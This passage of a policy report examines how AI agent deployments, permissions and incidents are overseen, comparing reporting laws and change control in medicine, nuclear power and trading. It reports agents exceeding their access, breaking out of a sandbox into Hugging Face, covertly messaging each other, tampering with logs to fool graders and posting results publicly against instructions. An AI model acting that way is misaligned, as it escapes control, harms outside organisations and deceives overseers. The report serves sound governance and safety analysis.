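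Developers have a good reason not to publish a detailed test, because an attacker could use it to pose as a suitable customer. That reason doesn't apply to the number of recipients, the kinds of organisation they are or the job title of the person who approves them. These facts would be useful because a small group can grow. If a developer gives the less restricted version to 20 security companies and adds five more each month, 80 companies will have it after a year, each with its own staff and contractors. The developer may have vetted each one properly, but the original decision was about 20. OpenAI's framework might then require another review, if the safeguards report had assumed a small group. Under the other two frameworks, the growth alone would not clearly trigger one.

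### The model that OpenAI paused

Developers also decide how widely to use a model internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one such decision, about a model that can work alone for very long periods and that OpenAI had earlier credited with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company began with limited internal use under monitoring, and staff soon saw the model take unwanted actions that the existing tests had not revealed.

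The problem arose partly because the tests and safeguards suited shorter tasks. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, but each step of a long task can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the overall result. Some effects also reached outside the company, even though the model was restricted to internal use. In one evaluation, staff told the model to share its results only on the company's Slack, but it also posted them to a public software project. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen and used the method.

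OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the failures that staff had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

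This way of making a deployment decision has many advantages. OpenAI started small, watched what happened, stopped, and tested its fixes before starting again. A regulator reading the original test results would have had no reason to object to the model, because the tests had missed the problem. Only people using the model could have found these failures so quickly.

However, the evidence that it was safe to resume is fairly weak. OpenAI gives no figures for how many bad actions the monitor caught or missed. It also warns that the model would not necessarily repeat its misbehavior when a situation was replayed, so a replay without misbehavior could be partly luck. The "low severity" cases include one in which the model tried and failed, without a good reason, to access other employees' computing resources. Some reviewers would have rated that as more severe. OpenAI doesn't explain who ordered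 the pause, how long it lasted or who approved the return, and the public learned about all of it only after access was restored.

By November, OpenAI had a more formal process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it doesn't necessarily review them all. The company also monitors all internal use that involves tools.

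Reviews between stages are an improvement, but a model's access can change a great deal within one stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the new process, explains that employees can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A model that starts with Slack and later gets access to the code repositories has not moved to a new stage. OpenAI intends the protections at each stage to match the model's access, but it is less clear whether each new connection prompts someone to check that they do.

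### Companies that use agents

Most deployers have no published framework and no equivalent of a Responsible Scaling Officer. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes an October 2026 survey of 1,100 people who make IT and security decisions. 70% said their organisation now lets AI make decisions and take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live production environment with nobody checking its work. 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

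Of the respondents, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both answers can be honest, since a manager may have a dashboard of connected systems but lack the record of each agent's actions that investigators need after an accident.

Three-quarters of the organisations had experienced an AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen one access data it was not supposed to, or start an unapproved action. Most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than trying to predict every threat. Yet only about a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option.

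Help Net Security does not identify who commissioned the survey or explain how the respondents were chosen. The only expert in the article is Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for restricting which computer systems can reach each other and so stands to benefit from the finding that companies neglect hard limits on access. The finding may still be true, but the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret, because an organisation that stopped approving one trivial action would count the same as one that handed over its payments. The difference between 84% and 49% is more informative because it compares two answers within the same survey.

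Nandakumara's explanation for the missing limits sounds realistic. It is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to break a useful workflow, so companies plan to tighten access later but rarely do. At the online shop, a narrow credential for the assistant might have taken the engineer a day to set up, while the administrator credential worked immediately.

He thinks the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the results, while the head of security should control what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. This division is sensible because a security team can't easily judge whether refunds are worth automating, and a product manager may not understand what a credential unlocks. But it requires the product manager to tell the security team when the agent's job changes.

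A register would give them a place to do so. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, published a paper on 19 October 2026 about registering agents together with their owners, access and controls. For the shop, such a register might have listed the product manager as the assistant's owner and "read orders" as its access. The owner could have seen the change if the engineer who attached the administrator credential had updated the entry. Otherwise, anyone who compared the register with the live credentials would have found the mismatch. Without that comparison, a register can easily become outdated, showing only what agents could do when they were installed.

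Singapore's framework for agentic AI, the IMDA guidance described earlier, also puts most of the responsibility on the deployer. Wang classes it as strongly "downstream" because organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy, whereas he thinks EU law leans towards the provider. IMDA advises giving every agent its own identity, which would make a register much more useful, because no one can trace an action to a particular agent when several agents and staff share a password. But the framework is guidance, so it does not require companies to follow this advice.

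### Speed and caution

Wang wants deployers to have the final say over particular actions because they bear the consequences. A model's developer does not know a customer's contracts, approval procedures or local laws, so giving the developer control over individual actions would create what he calls "authority without consequence". This is a good argument for letting a shop decide about refunds, because the shop loses the money. It is much less convincing for a hiring agent, because most of the agent's mistakes hurt the applicants it rejects. An employer can save time by no longer requiring a recruiter to approve the agent's decisions, and never learn how many good candidates it lost.

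Developers have the same problem on a larger scale, and they acknowledge it. Anthropic writes that its safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which is one reason it publishes goals for that work. It also argues that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That could well be right, but every developer can make the same argument, which gives each a reason to continue.

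All three frameworks let competitors' behaviour affect how much protection is enough. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and conclude that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind can count the weaker protections on other public models as a reason its own release adds little risk. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce its risks to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. Each clause makes sense for a single company, but together they could lower standards a little with each release.

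Companies do sometimes choose caution over speed. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped internal work in which models could run code or use internet-connected tools, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, meaning access that stays open even when no one needs it. The new requirements caused significant costs and delays to research, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says staff could not continue work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

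The company made these expensive decisions within weeks, much faster than any legislature could have, but it did so after a serious incident, with the press and politicians watching. A routine request for one more credential gets far less attention. The person making it can usually show exactly what a delay will cost, while anyone who objects can only describe something that might go wrong.

Who objects therefore matters, and outsiders often can't tell how strong that person's position is. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Reading the framework would not settle the matter, because a company can change how many people apply its policy and whom they answer to without changing the policy's text.

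Companies can keep making most of these decisions themselves, but the person who wants a change should not be the only one to judge its risk. Even without a new law, a company can require a second person to approve new credentials, disabled safeguards and large increases in scale. For a company the size of the shop, this might take ten minutes a week, and it would leave a dated record of who requested and who approved each change.

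## What does review after an incident bring to light?

A credential that gives an AI agent far too much access can stay in use for months without anyone outside the company knowing. Most reporting laws apply only once there is serious harm, so regulators usually don't learn of the credential until something goes wrong. The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack led to two long reports, a legislative hearing and a state investigation, yet a California official told legislators that it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

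### What companies must report, and how soon

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives a developer between two and 15 days from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, not proof.

California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA lists four kinds:

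- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury,
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm,
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury, or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

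Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found the same definition in New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315.

| Rule | What must have happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
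| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days |

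Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

The incident reports required by California and New York can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use. The Code asks for much more, including the chain of events, an update every four weeks, and a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. The first summary from the California Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027, and New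 York's is due a year later.

The European Union's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a listed harm. The range of deadlines in the table comes from the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The duty probably has little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules begin in December 2027, because those rules define which systems count as high-risk.

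None of these rules would reveal the online shop's administrator credential. The shop is not a developer of advanced models, its assistant is not high-risk, and nobody had lost anything before the faulty refunds. The shop would have none of these duties even if it lost £96,000 in one night.

### OpenAI's decisions before the attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is the main source for what its staff decided.

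Staff set network access separately for each training or testing job. Some jobs were meant to have no internet access, while others had limited browsing or could fetch software through an internal server. Many jobs used the same credential for that server. OpenAI had also switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

No law clearly required anyone to review these settings beforehand. SB 53 covers decisions to use a model "extensively internally", and a test probably doesn't count. The Code lets developers choose their own trigger points. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest because it includes extra safeguards for large-scale internal use, but it doesn't mention shared credentials.

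Agents in training runs began using the software server to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had found a way through it to the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access around that time. In its account of that month, OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did next. None of the reporting laws applied, because nobody had suffered serious harm.

A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Nobody outside had to approve that advice. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation and who can pause or restart a run, which suggests that the on-call staff had little such guidance.

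The agents' activity brought down the server late on 4 July, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, then removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw the agents had used. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

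Of the four decisions, the restart was the easiest to review in advance, because OpenAI knew about a serious failure and had a specific new configuration to assess. But no law required an outsider to approve it, and OpenAI describes the restart in one sentence, without saying who approved it or why. OpenAI also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. The software's maker learned of the flaw within days because security teams have a standard way to report flaws, but there was no similar procedure for telling an outsider how the agents had behaved.

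The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the breach. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, eight weeks after the internal team noticed the first signs.

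### Was OpenAI legally required to report it?

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The first three kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth, which covers deception, could apply.

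In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI. They thought the exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The hardest condition to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

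More evidence came out after the hearing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scoring system would accept their cheating. OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of what they had done. These findings make the case for deception considerably stronger than it was on 10 August. Whether the condition about catastrophic risk is met remains debatable, although OpenAI calls the agents' abilities a "critical shift in the security landscape".

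Arnold and Llerena point out a circular problem in the law. It makes reporting conditional on finding that an incident involved deception or increased the risk, but a company often can't tell whether it did until it has investigated. An earlier version of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, was somewhat better in this respect. It defined a safety incident by whether it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", without requiring the harm itself. In 2026 the legislature replaced it with a version that matches California's.

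The EU Code's category for a serious cybersecurity breach fits the attack much better. If the Code covered the models involved, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report. That deadline would not have revealed the problem any sooner, because it counts from when OpenAI recognised its models' involvement.

### Anthropic's evaluations and the Medicare portal

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of which dated back to April. The evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet connection when it did. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

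These cases differ from OpenAI's because nobody had decided to grant the access. Reviewing what the models had done revealed the mistake, although a quick check of the connection before the test could have done so too. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's openness may have encouraged Anthropic to look, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The access to the Medicare portal, part of Australia's public health insurance system, took place in June, and the government learned of it in September. A three-month gap would not necessarily break a deadline like those in the table, because those deadlines start when a company discovers the access, not when it happens. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore report later than one that notices the problem the same day.

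Sometimes the press is the first to reveal an incident. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. The number of similar incidents that have stayed secret is unknown.

### What a review can change

The Hugging Face review led to major changes at OpenAI. High-risk workloads can no longer connect to the internet, either directly or through another system. The company is extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the on-call staff had to find a reason to stop the run.

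As part of the review, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model would attack the infrastructure around it during these evaluations. Adding ChatGPT's software and system prompt could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI designed the test after the incident and took the measurement itself, but the result suggests that the decision to run the models without their usual software and system prompt was very important.

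OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. It had opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants SB 53 strengthened.

Review has done less to force disclosure. OpenAI published its account voluntarily, and Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records "to little avail". California's Attorney General has announced an investigation, which could reveal more.

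Nobody has yet established liability. SB 53's penalties depend on a breach of that law or of the company's published framework, and a risky setting may breach neither. When New York's law takes effect, only the state's Attorney General will be able to enforce it, and the insurance publisher IRMI notes that it gives private parties no right to sue. A victim such as Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary law, for example by arguing that OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI's report would help, because it gives dates for the early warnings and includes OpenAI's admission that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". For that reason, another company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to publish less. To reduce this fear of liability, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant can still use the facts in it.

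### What outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they explicitly note.

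The investigation corrected part of OpenAI's account, which describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. A company that accepted the first explanation might focus on hiding the answers, which would not have addressed the main reason for the attack.

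But OpenAI also decided what the investigators would look at. Their work covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week, so it left out May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or whether the company had responded properly to what it knew. These limits excluded the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July, although both fell within the dates covered. The investigators could therefore study the agents' decisions in detail, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the human decisions.

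The company under investigation should not be the one to rule out questions about its own conduct, though there are reasons for a narrow scope. Three people could not have investigated everything in six days, and the agents' behaviour was new and worth understanding quickly. A company may also refuse to invite any investigators if it has to give them unlimited access. The Decoder reports that METR is asking for deeper access in future, including the ability to search training data for similar behaviour.

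Missing records also limit what a review can find. The Code warns that information about the lead-up to an incident can be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company knows it needs it. OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct many of the agents' actions to the minute, even though some agents had tried to alter the records. Records of human decisions can be much less detailed. The shop's logs might show every refund but not who attached the administrator credential. Because the operations team uses the same credential, the logs might not even show which actions were the agent's.

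Hindsight also makes a decision look worse than it was. A hacking test will set off security alarms, and the on-call staff on 27 June may have seen many that meant nothing. Nobody can fairly judge their advice without knowing how many. It is more useful to ask whether the information from May had reached the staff, and whether someone with more authority should have made the decision. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the company improved its methods for finding this behaviour after it knew what to look for, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch something different.

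Even a perfect review can't reverse some effects of an incident. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it couldn't undo the agents' download of four of its private code repositories.

### Should companies report near misses?

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers don't have to report each one separately. They may include near-miss data in a serious incident report if it seems connected, but they can keep most near misses internal.

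The main argument for wider reporting is that an authority would learn of problems sooner. If OpenAI had been required to report the forbidden internet access within 72 hours of noticing it, an authority would have known by about 29 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have fallen around 10 June, also before the attack. If the duty had begun only with the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, but a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. It is less certain that an authority would have understood the report or acted on it.

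Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. They think the states can use a wide definition because they require so little information in each report.

A strict reading of "could have happened" might produce thousands of reports a week, because agents constantly try forbidden actions and sandboxes usually stop them. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A duty to report problems can also discourage a company from looking for them. To address this, Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reports by testing less. They also suggest periodic reports that combine and anonymise events, with urgent deadlines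 only for the most severe.

Requiring companies to report only the cases in which an agent got past a limit on its access would solve much of the volume problem. This narrower duty would have covered the events of late May, and probably the administrator break-in of late June. It would not cover a dangerous permission that no agent has yet misused. For example, the credential that many of OpenAI's workloads shared was a poor choice from the start, but it was not a near miss until an agent exploited it.

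### Who is protected for speaking up?

Whistleblowing is the only form of disclosure here that doesn't depend on an incident, because an employee can warn about a permission before anything happens. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). The San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments left out thousands of junior and mid-level staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers and outside partners. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all of them.

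The protections also cover a narrow range of concerns. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* supports protecting employees without requiring them to show a clear breach of the law. But the risk they report must meet the law's definition of catastrophic, so an engineer worried about a shared credential would have to connect it to a disaster on that scale. The law doesn't protect staff at outside evaluators, even though an outside partner built the misconfigured evaluations that Anthropic disclosed.

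In Europe, the Code mentions non-retaliation against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The experts who chaired its drafting considered existing legal protection too limited and recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for anonymous reports.

Wider protection has drawbacks. Descriptions of permissions and security gaps are useful to attackers, so a careless disclosure could cause the harm an employee fears. A junior engineer may see an alarming setting without knowing about the safeguard behind it. Companies might also respond by limiting who sees sensitive information, as Anthropic already does with its unredacted Risk Reports, and that would leave fewer people able to notice a problem.

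Most of these drawbacks are much smaller if the employee reports confidentially to a regulator instead of the press. The regulator can ask the company about the missing safeguard without revealing it to attackers. The engineers, contractors and evaluators who work with a bad permission every day are the most likely to notice it, but SB 53's protections exclude many of them. It would make sense to protect anyone who confidentially reports a serious safety concern to a regulator in good faith, whatever their job title.

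## How do other regulated industries oversee routine changes?

Medical software, nuclear reactors and trading systems all change between formal approvals. Their regulators rely on change control, a procedure for sorting proposed changes into those a company may make alone and those that need further review or outside approval. The company must classify each change before making it, so there should be a record of the decision even if nothing goes wrong.

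### Medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device may need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain AI software every few months. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead submit a plan for future changes along with the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact.

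Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without seeking separate authorisation for each significant one, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the manufacturer must still meet labelling and quality system requirements, and that some modifications still need a new submission.

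In a hypothetical example, a company makes a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and it expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan could list retraining on images from those scanners and set a test that every retrained version must pass. It could also assess the risk that retraining makes the program better on new scanners but worse on old ones. The company could then release each update that passed the test. The plan would not cover a function that recommended drug doses.

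The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes to learning systems. The FDA can reject a plan that is too vague before the manufacturer relies on it, but under the EU Act, a vendor of hiring software usually assesses its own plan. A plan also covers only the changes its author foresaw. A vendor could plan for model updates and a fixed list of tools, but not for the tools that thousands of customers will connect on their own.

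### Nuclear reactors

Each US nuclear reactor has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and evaluates possible accidents. Under the federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), the operator may change the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment only if the change does not require new technical specifications in the licence and does not meet any of eight criteria.

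Four of the criteria apply if a change causes "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of accidents the report covers, or in the likelihood or consequences of malfunctions in equipment important to safety. Two others apply if the change makes possible a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. Another protects the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last applies if the operator departs from the report's method of evaluation. This criterion stops operators from making a change look safe by switching to a more lenient calculation.

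The rule covers procedures as well as equipment, including the actions and response times that the report assumes of staff. A new shift pattern that slowed an emergency response could therefore count as a change. The equivalent for an AI agent would be no longer having a person approve its actions. The rule also covers tests that use equipment outside its design limits. A similar provision would be a useful addition to AI rules, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

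A nuclear plant operator must record why each change it approves itself needed no licence amendment. It keeps records about procedures or tests for five years and records about the plant until the licence ends. At least every 24 months, it sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives guidance on which changes need a recorded evaluation and which need prior approval. The NRC may learn of a misjudged change up to two years after it is made, but it can then read the operator's reasoning.

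The rule is weaker on small changes that add up. Once the operator approves a change, it becomes part of the updated safety report, so the operator compares the next change with the plant as already altered. The rule does not require the operator to add up a series of minimal increases, although an inspector could do so from the records.

### Trading algorithms

Trading is closer to AI agents in that firms change their software often and a fault can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before using or substantially updating it. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. A designated person must also review any material change to the live trading environment beforehand, with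 larger changes reviewed in more depth.

A trading firm must record when each material software change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The online shop had no such record of the administrator credential. A credential may not count as software, but the regulation also requires further testing after a substantial change in an algorithm's access to a trading venue. Most AI rules, by contrast, don't mention permissions.

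The regulation also covers scale. A firm must set limits in advance on the number and value of an algorithm's orders, how many financial instruments it trades, and how many venues it trades on. Every year, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The shop went from 20 copies of its assistant to 200, five times the 40 copies that such a test would have covered.

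If something goes wrong, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, though this doesn't undo trades that have already gone through. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, because otherwise it might have to cancel everything to stop one fault.

The regulation does not define "material change". ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets supervisor, defines it as "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm or trading system. Its examples include using an algorithm in a new market, changing the threshold of a safeguard, replacing an outside supplier and retraining a machine-learning component. A firm that buys its algorithms remains fully responsible for them, and its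 contracts should let it suspend them without the supplier's consent. If the shop were a trading firm, it would have been responsible for the vendor's new model.

In its advice on AI, ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested. It expects firms to manage that risk but does not give them a formula. ESMA's definition would be very hard to apply to an agent, because the tests in *Beyond accuracy* suggest that almost any edit to a prompt "may alter" what the agent does.

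### Exchanges and clearing houses

The US rules for exchanges, clearing agencies and similar bodies put more weight on reporting. *Regulation SCI* (2014) requires these bodies to have procedures for testing every change to their systems before they implement it. They must also report material changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 30 days after the end of each quarter. Each report covers that quarter and the next two. The report due by 30 April therefore includes changes planned for September, and the SEC can ask about them while there is still time to alter them.

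Each exchange writes its own criteria for what is material. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers much the same freedom, but the SEC's rule, unlike SB 53, requires the criteria to be "reasonable" and requires regular reports to the regulator on the changes themselves. An exchange must also promptly correct a material omission from an earlier report. The rule requires an objective reviewer with suitable experience to examine the systems at least once a year, and the results go to both the board and the SEC.

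The SEC requires immediate notice of system disruptions and intrusions, but only a quarterly summary of those that had little or no effect. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar approach for AI incidents.

| | Who classifies a change | Threshold | Are small changes added up? | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | The manufacturer, against a plan the FDA has authorised | Whether the plan covers the change | Depends on the tests in the plan | The plan, before the device goes on sale |
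| 10 CFR 50.59 | The operator, using the regulator's criteria | "More than a minimal increase", or a new kind of accident or malfunction | Not required, and the baseline moves with each change | Applications for larger changes, and summaries of the rest at least every 24 months |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | The trading firm | "Material change" or "substantial update" | ESMA expects firms to manage the risk | The firm's records, when supervisors check them |
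| Regulation SCI | The exchange, using its own written criteria | "Material", as the exchange reasonably defines it | Depends on the exchange's criteria | Quarterly reports of past, current and planned changes, and an annual review |

In all four regimes, the company makes the first judgement about a change, so AI developers are not unusual in doing the same. The regimes differ in who writes the test the company applies and how much of the company's reasoning the regulator sees. The nuclear rule is the most demanding on both counts, and a company could try applying the rule's questions to an AI system.

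### Write access to a production database

Suppose the engineer at the online shop proposes giving the assistant write access to the production database, the live record of every order, instead of borrowing the administrator credential. The assistant can currently only read the database, and she wants it to correct mistakes itself. The shop has updated its risk assessment to cover wrong answers and wrong refunds of up to £40. The table adapts the eight criteria of 50.59 to her proposal.

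| Criterion | Question for the shop | Can the shop answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known accidents become more frequent | Will wrong refunds happen more often? | There is no agreed way to measure an agent's error rate, or to decide what increase is minimal |
| Safety equipment becomes more likely to malfunction | Will safeguards fail more often? | Yes for a fixed refund limit, but there is no agreed failure rate for a model's refusal to follow a bad request |
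| Known accidents have worse consequences | Could a mistake cost more than before? | Roughly, from the number of orders within reach and the age of the last backup |
| Malfunctions of safety equipment have worse consequences | What could the assistant damage if a safeguard failed? | Roughly, in the same way |
| A new type of accident becomes possible | Could something happen that the assessment left out? | Yes, the assistant could delete or corrupt orders |
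| A malfunction could have a new result | Could an old fault have a new effect? | Yes, ignoring an instruction to leave orders alone was harmless with read-only access |
| A barrier's limit changes | Does the proposal move a fixed limit on damage? | Yes if read-only access counts as a barrier, but there is no agreed list of barriers for AI |
| The method of evaluation changes | Has the shop changed how it tests the assistant? | There is no agreed method to depart from |

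The proposal fails the screen because corrupted orders are a new type of accident, which the shop can see without measuring anything. Someone other than the engineer would therefore have to approve the change. That person might well agree, perhaps on condition that the shop backs up its orders every hour.

The missing measures matter more for the next change. Suppose the shop gets its approval, adds corrupted orders to the assessment, and finds that the assistant gets 1% of its edits wrong. The vendor then offers a newer model. Corrupted orders are now a known accident, so the shop has to determine whether the new model would cause more than a minimal increase in their frequency.

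If the shop decides that a rise from 1% to 1.1% is the most it can accept, it would need to test about 163,000 edits with each model to tell those rates apart, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. The test edits would also have to resemble real ones, and another update a week later would make the result out of date.

This kind of question is easier for reactor operators, though they argue about it too. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule, would let them use quantitative risk results to show that an increase in accident frequency or the likelihood of malfunctions is no more than minimal. That helps only an operator with a credible risk model, which the shop doesn't have.

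The shop would do better to limit the consequences of a fault. If the credential can change only delivery addresses, and only 50 an hour, a fault lasting twelve hours can corrupt at most 600 addresses, whatever the error rate. An engineer could check that limit in an afternoon. But the assistant would be less useful, because it could no longer fix a wrong price or a missing item.

### How far does the comparison hold?

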